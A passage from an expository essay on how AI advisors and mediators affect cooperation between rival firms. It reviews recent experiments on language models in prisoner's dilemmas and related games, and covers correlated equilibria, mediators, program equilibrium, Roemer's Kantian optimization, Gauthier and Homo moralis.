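Tests of newer models give less support to the idea that reasoning itself reduces cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, an instruction that makes them more like loyal advisors to selfish principals. In games played once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so with reasoning on or off, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

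The same models cooperated much more when each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Their average payoff rose from 7% to 59% of the possible gain from full cooperation. Gemini 3 Flash reached 63% with reasoning and 65% without. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, and the average rose to 99%. Selfish goals and competition between models didn't prevent cooperation when the game gave players a reason to cooperate.

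Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games with a visible end. Across ten cooperation games, including the running example, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 39.8% without. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 26.5% and 28.5%. Differences between models were far larger:

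| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10, the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to the reputation model of Kreps and his co-authors. But Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies, so there is a simpler explanation. Against grim trigger, the best reply in ten rounds of the running example is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 for cooperating throughout. A model can find this plan by looking just one step back from the end. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro are also imprecise, because each model played each opponent only once in each game.

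de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found similar differences in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time overall. But when a partner had generally rewarded cooperation, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if the partner had a bad one.

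By cooperating in the last round, Claude gave up the chance to earn 7 points instead of 5. An AI that reliably cooperates in the last round resembles the committed player in the reputation model. If some firms use such an AI and their rivals can't tell which, even a calculating rival has a reason to cooperate for most of the contest. If rivals can identify the AI, they can wait until the last round to exploit it.

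The newer models were also better at identifying when cooperation is the best strategy. de Melo and colleagues tested them on a game in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. The newer models cooperated every time, while older models that didn't reason before answering cooperated only about 60% of the time. Since the newer models also differ in size and training, reasoning may not be the only cause.

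### Why more intelligent groups can cooperate more

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) found that intelligence can have the opposite effect from the one the early AI experiments suggested. They grouped people by intelligence test score and had them play repeated games within their groups. The more intelligent groups eventually cooperated much more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

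An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), describes how the difference developed. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, then cooperation rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. But when another round was less likely, both cooperated equally often. The more intelligent participants apparently cooperated more because they saw the value of future cooperation, not because they were kinder.

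This can be reconciled with the results from Li and Shirado's one-shot games. Racing is best for a selfish firm that meets its rival only once, but holding back can be best if they are likely to meet again. A player who calculates better should therefore defect more in one-shot games and cooperate more in repeated ones. In the human data used by *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Several of the language models cooperated at high rates in both cases.

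Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version of their public goods game, in which groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. The researchers deliberately didn't tell the models beforehand that there would be more rounds, and described future interactions as uncertain. A player who expected the current round to be the last had no selfish reason to contribute, so these results may not show that reasoning hurts cooperation when players expect the game to continue.

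Cooperation can also be rational when players don't know when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' behaviour in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with the prediction from backward induction. The models cooperated about 90% of the time through the last round, but nobody had told them when the game would end. The second version corrected the comparison.

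One set of results doesn't fit this explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, told seven models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and asked them to maximise their long-term total. Written reasoning still often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B could see the last 80 rounds and cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning, but 7% with it. The models' written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

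Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the future in a public goods game. When the model could see 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in a trust game it hadn't trained on. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the training may have taught the model to cooperate as well as to reason differently.

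Other kinds of training can make a long history more harmful to cooperation. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models at different stages of training. Showing the models the last 40 rounds instead of the last two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point when they had only learned to predict text. The drop was 8 points after they had also trained on example answers, and 11 after a further stage that rewarded preferred answers.

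With a 99% chance of another round, the models that stopped cooperating were probably reasoning poorly. In the running example, holding back against a firm that follows grim trigger would earn 300 points, while racing would earn only 104. An advisor who recommended racing against such a firm because of a few breaches by others long ago would be making a serious mistake that a better advisor would avoid.

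## Advisors who coordinate: correlated recommendations and mediators

So far each advisor has worked for one firm, but two firms could also use a third party. How much it can help depends on its powers. A coordinator only sends each firm a recommendation, which the firm can ignore. A mediator acts for the firms that sign up with it. Firms may not need a third party if both let software decide, because each program can read the other's code before choosing. In the running example, recommendations alone can't end the race, but a mediator or a pair of programs can.

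### Recommendations from a common source

*(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes two drivers who approach a crossing and can't see each other. A traffic light shows green to one and red to the other. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go, so stopping is best. The light works without enforcement because each driver wants to obey it if the other does.

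Robert Aumann generalised this idea in 1974. A coordinator draws a combination of moves at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only their own move. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player who receives a recommendation can expect to do better by disobeying it, assuming that the others obey theirs. This requirement is called the obedience condition.

No such scheme can help in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the coordinator tells A to hold back, and A infers that B was told the same with probability s. If B obeys, A can expect 3s points from holding back and 5s + (1 − s) from racing. Racing is better by 1 + s points, so A will disobey whatever s is. The same is true for B. The only recommendation both firms will follow is to race, which they would have done anyway.

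Sharing information without a coordinator doesn't help the advisors avoid mutual defection. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) proved that players must end up in a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same beliefs, differ only in what they have learned since, and each do what is best given their own beliefs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect.

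People find this hard to accept even when they have no stake in the game. Anufriev and colleagues asked 100 students to design recommendations for pairs of robots, each of which followed a recommendation only when doing so was in its own interest. The students earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and they had five attempts at each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, 37% found the best workable design, which was always to recommend defection. Many kept giving too much weight to joint cooperation. In two versions of chicken, 93% and 96% found a design that the robots would follow, but only 18% and 30% found the best one.

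### Why recommendations help in chicken

In the earlier game of chicken, with payoffs of 3, 3.5, −1.5 and −2, two firms that choose independently at random expect 0.75 points each. Suppose a coordinator draws one of these outcomes instead:

| Outcome drawn | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 1/3 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Only B races | 1/3 | −1.5 | 3.5 |

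If both firms obey, each gets (3 + 3.5 − 1.5)/3, or about 1.67 points on average.

If the coordinator tells A to race, A can infer that B will hold back, because the coordinator never tells both to race. A gets 3.5 by obeying and 3 by disobeying, so it obeys. If the coordinator tells A to hold back, B is equally likely to hold back or to race. Holding back then gives A (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75 on average, and racing gives (3.5 − 2)/2 = 0.75. A gains nothing by disobeying, so the obedience condition just holds. If the coordinator recommended joint restraint any more often, a firm told to hold back would do better to race. If it recommended joint restraint slightly less often, 30% of the time, both firms would strictly prefer to obey and would still get 1.6 points each on average.

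The scheme depends on secrecy. If A learned that the coordinator had told both firms to hold back, A would race and get 3.5 instead of 3. If both firms could always see the whole draw, they would ignore any recommendation of joint restraint and be back in the original game of chicken. If they then chose at random as before, their average payoff would fall from 1.67 to about 0.92. They would do slightly better with a public coin toss to decide which one races, giving each firm 1 point on average.

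This creates a problem for a loyal advisor, who is supposed to know as much about the rival as anyone could. If the advisor learns that B will hold back, it must tell A to race. For the same reason, the coordinator can't also be A's loyal advisor. When it draws joint restraint, it knows that A could gain half a point by racing, and it keeps this from A. Before the draw, however, A's advisor should recommend using a coordinator whose messages to B are hidden from both A and the advisor.

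### Do people follow the recommendations?

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma (2007) gave players of chicken private recommendations. Obeying would have earned each player about 31 points on average, versus about 20 for choosing independently at random. Players followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. They usually followed them more often when their partner was a computer program that always obeyed, so some of the disobedience probably came from doubts about whether the other player would obey.

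People might do what an experimenter recommends, especially if doing so promises more money. To test this, Duffy and Feltovich tried four sets of odds, which were known to everyone, with 192 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each participant played 20 rounds of chicken with recommendations and 20 without, against changing partners. A player earned 9 for defecting alone, 7 for joint cooperation, 3 for cooperating alone and 0 for joint defection. The fourth column of the table shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations if players had ignored them and chosen at random as in the mixed equilibrium.

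| Odds of each recommendation | Average payoff if all obey | Followed | Matches by chance | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate 1/3, one defects 2/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| One defects, always | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| One defects 80%, both defect 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both cooperate 80%, one defects 20% | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The last set of odds is the only one that isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to cooperate could expect 6.56 points by obeying and 8 by defecting. This set offered the highest payoff, but participants largely ignored it, and by the last five rounds they followed only 51% of its recommendations. They evidently weren't just trying to please the experimenters. The third set is a correlated equilibrium, but a worse one than choosing at random, and it also had little effect.

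The first two sets changed what people did but didn't raise their payoffs much. Participants averaged 5.39 points without recommendations, and the differences in payoffs between the four versions were too small to be statistically significant. In the first version, obeying was good advice even though partners disobeyed about a quarter of the time. A player told to cooperate could expect about 5.0 points by obeying and 4.5 by defecting. A loyal advisor who knew these figures would have told the participants to obey more often.

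### Mediators that act for those who sign up

A mediator can do more than a coordinator because it makes the move for players who sign up. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), and Tennenholtz applies it to a prisoner's dilemma in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both sign up, but will defect for a player who signs up alone. Nobody has to sign up, and the mediator can't punish anyone who stays out.

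With the payoffs of the running example, each firm now has three choices:

| | B holds back | B races | B signs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A signs up | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back on its own, the mediator races for A, and A gets 5, the same as if it had raced itself. If B races, the mediator also races for A, and A gets 1 either way. If B signs up, A gets 3 by signing up and 1 by racing. Signing up is therefore better for A than racing when B also signs up, and equally good otherwise. It is always better than holding back without the mediator, which gives A 3, 0 and 0 in these three cases.

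A loyal advisor should therefore recommend signing up, without having to predict what B will do or ask A to sacrifice anything. B's advisor should do the same, and both firms then get 3. The argument for racing relied on the assumptions that the advisor couldn't add moves and that B's choice didn't depend on the advice to A. The mediator adds a move, and how it acts on B's behalf depends on whether A has signed up.

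Both firms racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that is certain its rival will race gains nothing by signing up. Even a small reduction in its payoff could then deter it from signing up. If signing up reduces A's payoff by 0.1 points, A should do it only if B is at least 5% likely to sign up too. That threshold is much lower than in the stag hunt described earlier, where A needed to be two thirds sure of B.

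According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a similar mediator exists for every symmetric game. Each player does best by signing up if everyone else does, and the mediator achieves the highest possible total payoff.

Tennenholtz also describes a mediator that can only promise payments, not act for the players. This is enough to solve the stag hunt. In the earlier example, a firm that holds back while its rival races gets −2.5, compared with −1.5 if it races too. Suppose a trusted government promises 1.1 points to any firm that holds back alone. That firm would now get −1.4, so holding back is dominant for both firms. Both hold back, and the government never has to pay. Promises can bring about an outcome without any payment only if it was already a Nash equilibrium. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium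 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the government would have to pay each firm more than 2 points to get both to hold back.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed that each player submit a computer program that can read the other's text before choosing a move. Such a program can act like the agent described earlier, which holds back only if its rival's agent has the same instruction. Neither firm gains by changing this program while its rival uses it, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

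Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, whether or not they randomize, provided each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit that player to. The folk theorem gives a similar result for repeated play, but programs need only one round because they can respond to a breach before it happens.

Matching texts is fragile, however. If an engineer at A adds one extra space, the programs no longer match and both race. Looser conditions can cause other problems. If each program copies the other's move, both holding back and both racing fit the instructions, so the instructions don't determine which will happen. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example in which no outcome fits. Two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, so each price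 would have to be $50 below the other.

Some newer programs don't need identical texts. One kind holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it, so two such programs can cooperate even if different engineers wrote them. But as with the agents described earlier, every version works only if each firm can check that the program it reads is the one its rival will run.

### Language models and mediators

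Tewolde and colleagues, whose tests of one-shot and repeated games appeared earlier, also compared several ways of helping language models cooperate. In the mediator version, each model proposed a rule for a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to let the winning mediator act for it. In the contract version, the models proposed payments between players that depended on what each did, and a contract took effect only if the players accepted it. In the reputation versions, the models met a new partner each round and could see that partner's past behaviour.

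The table gives average payoffs across four social dilemmas, scaled so that 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate. The last column comes from the simulation mentioned earlier, in which users switch between models.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also shown | 23% | not tested |
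| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made signing up an equilibrium. The figure was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the models could vote for it.

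Some models gained much more than others. With mediators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash reached 85–87%, while GPT-4o reached only 24%. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that signing up was the best choice but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. A better advisor would have corrected this mistake and earned its principal more.

Contracts produced the highest average at first but divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous. A loyal advisor therefore has to check both whether an agreement leads to cooperation and who benefits from it.

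These results show that current models can design and use a mediator in simple games. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would do so, because the models knew all the payoffs and the mediator always followed its published rule.

### What could go wrong with a mediator

Suppose the mediator makes mistakes. When only one firm signs up, it should race for that firm, but with probability x it holds back instead. If B signs up with probability s, A's average gain from signing up instead of racing is

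2s − x − 3sx.

With a 10% error rate, A should sign up only if B is at least about 6% likely to do so. With a 50% error rate, A should never sign up, however likely B is to join, because A would do at least as well by racing, since the mediator might hold back for B by mistake. Signing up remains good advice if the mediator is slightly unreliable, but A's advisor has to estimate both how reliable it is and what B will do.

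A mediator must also control what its members do. If A could sign up and then race in secret, it would get 5 while the mediator held back on B's behalf. Signing up would then be only a promise, and the firms would be back in the original prisoner's dilemma. An AI company would probably have to give the mediator control of something it needs in order to race, such as its computers. It would also have to be unable to take that control back as soon as its rival stopped. Ivanov and colleagues trained software agents and a mediator together in small games, and found that the mediator could achieve more when agents had to sign up for several rounds at a time.

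Outsiders are a harder problem in large groups. In the earlier example of ten firms that can each contribute 10 points to training experts, suppose a mediator contributes for everyone if all ten sign up and contributes nothing otherwise. Each firm ends with 30 points if all join and 10 if any firm refuses. Signing up is again never worse than contributing nothing, but a single firm can deprive the other nine of the benefit by refusing.

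The mediator could tolerate one outsider by contributing whenever at least nine firms sign up. If exactly nine do, each member ends with 27 points and the outsider with 37. No member wants to leave, because all would then fall to 10, but every firm would rather be the outsider. Ivanov and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiments. When they trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to sign up so that they could exploit those who had. They reduced this problem by also training the mediator to make signing up worthwhile for each agent.

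Groups of members might also leave together, but Tennenholtz reports that some mediators can prevent this for groups up to a certain size. For example, in a symmetric game with 120 players, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and ensure that no five or fewer players can all gain by leaving or changing their moves together.

Whoever writes the mediator's rule can favour one side. If both firms sign up, the mediator could always hold back for B but race for A half the time, which gives the same unequal averages of 4 and 1.5 as in the repeated game. B's advisor should still recommend signing up if this is the only mediator available. Each firm therefore has a reason to fight over the rule, and they may fail to agree on one even though both would gain from almost any rule. Rival states may find agreement especially difficult because they have no higher authority that both trust.

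If the firms in an AI race appoint an AI system as the mediator, they also let it decide how much control to hand over. People would keep more control if the mediator were a public body, or if the AI could only apply a simple rule that people had written and could replace at the end of each period.

Finally, a mediator serves its members, whose cooperation may hurt everyone else. Suppose customers gain 3 points from cheaper service for each firm that races. Joint racing then gives the customers 6 points and the firms a total of 2, while joint restraint gives the customers nothing and the firms a total of 6. By moving the firms from racing to restraint, the mediator makes them 4 points better off and their customers 6 points worse off. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements they tested could support this kind of collusion. If racing instead created a serious danger for the public,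 the same mediator could benefit everyone. An advisor loyal to a firm that cares only about its own profit would recommend signing up in both cases.

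## Kantian optimization as a different rule for advice

Unlike a mediator, which gives the firms a new move, Kantian optimization leaves the moves and payoffs unchanged. Under this rule, from the economist John Roemer, each player asks which action they would want everyone to take, rather than which action is the best reply to what the others do. In the running example, A compares 3 points if both hold back with 1 point if both race, so it holds back. B does the same, and each gets 3 without a contract, a mediator or a second round.

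Roemer (2018), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, stresses that such a player need not care about anyone else. A prefers joint restraint because A gets 3. Kantian optimization takes its name from Immanuel Kant's instruction to act only on a principle you could want everyone to follow. According to Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Roemer recognises that the connection to Kant is loose.

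The rule doesn't always recommend full restraint. If racing alone earned 8 points instead of 5, each firm would want both to hold back with probability 3/4, because the occasional 8 would raise its average payoff from 3 to 3.25.

### Two fishers on one lake

Suppose two fishers share a lake, and the more hours they fish in total, the fewer fish each hour brings in. If one fishes for x hours and the other for y hours, the first catches x(12 − x − y) fish.

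The best reply to a neighbour who fishes for y hours is (12 − y)/2 hours. If both give their best reply, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16. A Kantian fisher chooses the number of hours that would be best if both fished that long. This means maximising x(12 − 2x), which gives 3 hours and a catch of 18 each. But the best reply to a neighbour who fishes for 3 hours is still 4.5 hours.

| How the two fishers choose | Hours | Fish caught |
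|---|---|---|
| Both look for best replies | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Both use the Kantian rule | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 |
| One uses the Kantian rule, the other best-replies to it | 3 and 4.5 | 13.5 and 20.25 |

Suppose each fisher must decide which rule their advisor should use. A fisher does better with an advisor that looks for best replies, whether the neighbour's advisor is Kantian (20.25 against 18) or also looks for best replies (16 against 13.5). Yet both fishers do better if both advisors are Kantian (18 each) than if both look for best replies (16 each), so the choice between the rules is another prisoner's dilemma.

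### What the rule achieves if everyone follows it

A simple Kantian equilibrium is an action that every player would most want everyone to take. Roemer proved that such an equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if each player always gains when others contribute more, as with a public good, or always loses when others do more, as in the fishery.

To prove this for the fishery, suppose some other combination of hours were better for one fisher and worse for nobody. Whoever fishes least in that combination would do better still if everyone else cut back to the same number of hours. That person would then prefer everyone fishing those hours to everyone fishing the Kantian hours, which contradicts the definition of the Kantian hours.

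*How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) shows why the condition matters with the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 1 point if they meet at their own favourite, 0.75 if they meet at the other's, 0.01 if each goes alone to their own favourite, and 0 if each goes alone to the other's. If both choose their own favourite with the same probability, they average at most 0.44 points each. If one always goes to the other's favourite, and the other goes there 60% of the time, they average 0.45 and 0.6 points respectively.

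Fishers with different boats or tastes won't agree on how long everyone should fish. For such cases, Roemer (2010) had already proposed in *Kantian Equilibrium* that someone should fish 10% longer only if they would want everyone to fish 10% longer. A multiplicative Kantian equilibrium is a set of contributions that no player would want everyone to scale by the same factor. It is Pareto-optimal under the same condition as before, as long as everyone contributes something. Nobody fishing is also an equilibrium, because doubling zero hours changes nothing.

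In the two-person fishery, each fisher wants to scale the total to 6 hours, however they divide it. Five hours for one and one hour for the other is therefore also a multiplicative equilibrium, with catches of 30 and 6. Neither fisher could catch more without the other catching less, but the second would have caught 16 if both had played best replies. An advisor therefore can't promise that everyone will gain from the scaling rule, even if everyone adopts it.

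Roemer also defines an additive version, in which players ask whether they would want everyone to add or drop the same number of hours. Here only 3 hours each passes that test, so the fishers' catches depend on what they count as "the same change". Sloev and Lianos (2026) generalize this in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, proving that any interior Pareto-optimal outcome is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if people measure their actions from a suitable point. An advisor who recommends scaling is therefore already favoring a particular division of the gains.

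Roemer thinks many people naturally ask which action they would want everyone to take. He offers the multiplicative and additive versions of Kantian optimization as proposals that a fishing community could adopt, and doesn't claim that societies have discovered them.

### What happens to someone who follows it alone

A fisher who keeps to 3 hours while the neighbour fishes for 4.5 catches 13.5, and could have caught about 14.1 by fishing for 3.75 hours. The scaling rule does much worse in this fishery under the conditions that *Moral Geometry* gives for games between one player who best-replies and one who applies the rule.

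Suppose both start at 3 hours and the neighbour moves to 4.5. The total is now 7.5, so the Kantian would want both to fish 20% less, and cuts back to 2.4 hours. The neighbour's best reply is 4.8 hours, which makes the total 7.2, and the Kantian cuts back to 2 hours. This continues until the Kantian has almost stopped fishing and the neighbour is catching nearly 36 fish, twice as many as under joint restraint. *Moral Geometry* (2026) treats the choice of scale as part of the problem, which makes sense because the ordinary scale can leave one side with almost nothing.

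Roemer answers that people should, and mostly do, ask the Kantian question only when they trust others to ask it too. He calls such people conditional Kantians. Each has a threshold, the share of others who must cooperate before they will. Suppose that out of 100 fishers, 10 always show restraint (Roemer calls them saints), 40 never do, and the other 50 have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The saints persuade 5 more to join, those 5 persuade a few others, and the number settles at 20. Without the saints, restraint would die out, even though half of the fishers would join if enough others did.

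An honest advisor can help conditional Kantians by telling them how many people are cooperating. If the true figure is 20%, some who thought hardly anyone was cooperating will start cooperating again, and some who thought most people were cooperating will stop.

But trust doesn't explain why a self-interested fisher should cooperate. If A is sure that the neighbour will fish for 4 hours, A gains 1 fish by choosing the best reply instead of fishing for 3 hours. If A is sure that the neighbour will fish for only 3 hours, the gain rises to 2.25 fish. As in the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other player will cooperate makes defecting more profitable.

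### Is it rational, or is it moral?

Roemer has given different answers to this problem. In 2015 he argued that it isn't clear what rationality requires when everyone's welfare depends on everyone's actions, and questioned whether it was useful to call cooperation irrational if people evolved to do it. In 2018 he wrote that he did not claim asking the Kantian question was rational in a truly one-shot game, where the rational solution is a Nash equilibrium. He thought people were rarely in such games, because they usually know from experience and custom whom to trust.

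After Roemer's book *How We Cooperate* appeared in 2019, philosophers pressed him on whether the behaviour he describes is rational or moral. Sher (2020) took up the question in *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, as did Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees in *Kantian Kantian Optimization*. Roemer (2020) conceded in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* that he had been ambiguous about it.

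Under Roemer's rule, a player chooses the action they would want everyone to take, whereas under Kant's they choose the maxim, or principle behind an action, that they would want everyone to follow. If A may choose only between two actions, it would want everyone to hold back, so it holds back even against a rival who is certain to race. But A could also want everyone to follow the maxim "hold back if you expect your rival to, and otherwise race". Two firms that follow this maxim never exploit each other, and neither gets 0 if its forecast is right. The maxim is also less reliable, because two firms that expect each other to race will both do so, making both forecasts correct.

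A loyal advisor can accept the moral reading more easily than the rational one. If the principal wants to do its part, the advisor should treat that as one of the principal's goals. *Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland, 2024) imagines a thousand fishers who have agreed to help clean a polluted lake. One of them reasons that his help will be either unnecessary, because enough others will do their part, or wasted, because too few will. His forecast may well be correct, but he is making an exception of himself. If a fisher objects to making such an exception, his advisor shouldn't tell him to stay at home merely because one absence changes nothing.

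Some economists would account for this by adding points for the "warm glow" of doing the right thing. Roemer thinks that explanation reverses cause and effect. A father who helps his daughter with algebra may feel a glow when she understands it, but he helped her so she would learn. The same could be true of people who recycle when nobody is watching.

### Do people think this way?

Roemer's everyday examples include recycling, tipping, voting and paying taxes even when evaders are unlikely to be caught. In Britain during the Second World War, people spoke of "doing one's bit".

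Roemer also reinterprets an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues. One player could send money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the recipient could send some back. Someone who didn't yet know which role they would have should want the first player to send everything and the second to split the total equally. Three of 34 pairs did this, and four exchanged nothing. In 11 pairs the first player sent everything, and in nine of those the second player returned at least the original amount. Roemer concludes that about a third of the first players were using the Kantian rule. However, a selfish first player who expected a generous partner would also have sent everything, so the experiment doesn't show which reasoning the first players used.

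On a British farm, about 40 workers in a field shared a fixed wage bill in proportion to how much fruit each picked. When one worker picked faster, everyone else's share fell, and the workers picked more slowly the longer they spent under this scheme. The economists who ran the study left open whether the workers cared about each other or feared retaliation. Roemer thinks the workers had learned to reason in the Kantian way, which would mean that their cooperation hurt the farm's owner.

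It is often impossible to tell from outcomes alone whether players are Kantian or are each trying to maximise the group's total. Both kinds of behaviour lead to the same outcome when all players have the same preferences. Roemer proved that the outcomes can differ when preferences do, so experiments with players whose preferences differ would be more informative.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

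The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even a self-interested person has reason to cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the best reply. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who seem to be constrained maximizers too, and defects against everyone else.

Suppose A meets a constrained maximizer in the running example. If A is also one, they recognise each other with probability r and both hold back; otherwise both race. A can then expect 1 + 2r points. If A is instead a straightforward maximizer who is mistaken for a constrained one with probability e, A can expect 1 + 4e. The constrained disposition is therefore better if r is more than twice e. If only half the population are constrained maximizers, r must be more than 2.5 times e, because a constrained A will sometimes hold back against a straightforward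 maximizer by mistake.

A loyal advisor could therefore recommend that A become a constrained maximizer, if A can change its disposition and others can see the change. The benefit comes from how others respond, as it does with a visibly moral AI. Unlike Roemer's unconditional saint, a constrained maximizer tries to avoid helping people who won't cooperate.

Gauthier went further and argued that if a disposition is rational to have, it is also rational to act on. This is the weakest step. Suppose a billionaire pays a man to become disposed to give away his car whenever he hears a certain song. Taking the money may be rational, but that hardly makes it rational to give away the car once he has been paid. Similarly, once B has committed itself to hold back, A gains 2 points by racing, and an advisor who looks only at the remaining consequences must say so.

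Gauthier also wanted people to keep to terms they would have agreed on in a hypothetical bargain. Firm A can reasonably ask why a bargain it never made should bind it, especially since different hypothetical bargains would produce different terms. A real agreement that both firms can check avoids this problem.

### *Homo moralis* and linked choices

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) built the Kantian question into people's preferences. Their *Homo moralis* gives weight 1 − κ to the payoff from what the other player actually does, and weight κ to the payoff if the other player did the same as oneself. In the fishery, this means maximising

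(1 − κ)x(12 − x − y) + κx(12 − 2x).

A κ of 0 gives ordinary self-interest, and a κ of 1 gives the simple Kantian rule. Two fishers with a κ of one half each fish for about 3.4 hours and catch 17.6. If one of them instead faces a neighbour who looks only for best replies, that fisher catches 14.3 and the neighbour catches 19.0. Partly moral fishers gain less from cooperating with each other than full Kantians do, but they also lose less to a selfish neighbour.

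An advisor can serve *Homo moralis* without changing its own rule, because κ is part of the principal's preferences. The advisor still finds the best reply under those preferences.

Such preferences could survive if similar people tend to meet. Curry and Roemer, in *Evolutionary Stability of Kantian Optimization*, ask whether Kantian thinking could have an evolutionary advantage. In this fishery, it has none when people meet at random, because best-repliers who can tell whom they face catch more against either kind of neighbour. But suppose a share s of fishers always meet their own kind while the rest meet at random. A few Kantians among many best-repliers would then catch 18s + 13.5(1 − s) on average, which is more than the best-repliers' 16 if s is above 5/9. Alger and Weibull proved that when people can't see each other's preferences, evolution favours a κ equal to the degree to which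 people tend to meet their own kind.

Superrationality, a term from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, leads to similar choices for a different reason. Superrational players believe that others who reason as they do will reach the same answer. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that the neighbour will match A's hours, whatever they are, and will otherwise fish for 4 hours. If this link between their choices counts as a reason for choosing, which decision theorists dispute, A should fish for about 3.3 hours. The 50% is a belief about the neighbour that evidence can show to be wrong, whereas a κ of one half is a preference that A can keep even if the neighbour is certain to be selfish.

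*Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to AI assistants. AlphaBot always advises its users to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenBot detects when it is advising both players and advises both to cooperate. OpenBot's users do better, so AlphaBot loses customers or its makers change it. The post suggests that competition would eventually favour advice that works well when everyone in a similar position receives it.

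Readers of the post pointed out that a user could install OpenBot, let it tell the other side to cooperate, and then ignore its advice. One reader suggested that OpenBot would have to predict whether each user would obey, and recommend cooperation only if both probably would. The author agreed. If its predictions are good enough, OpenBot will tell the other side to defect if A plans to disobey, so A can expect 3 points by planning to obey and 1 by planning to disobey. Or the app could make the decision itself, which would turn it into a mediator. Without such a safeguard, it is fair to complain, as one reader did in *Immanuel Kant and the Decision Theory App Store*, that telling someone to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is to some extent a way of harming them.

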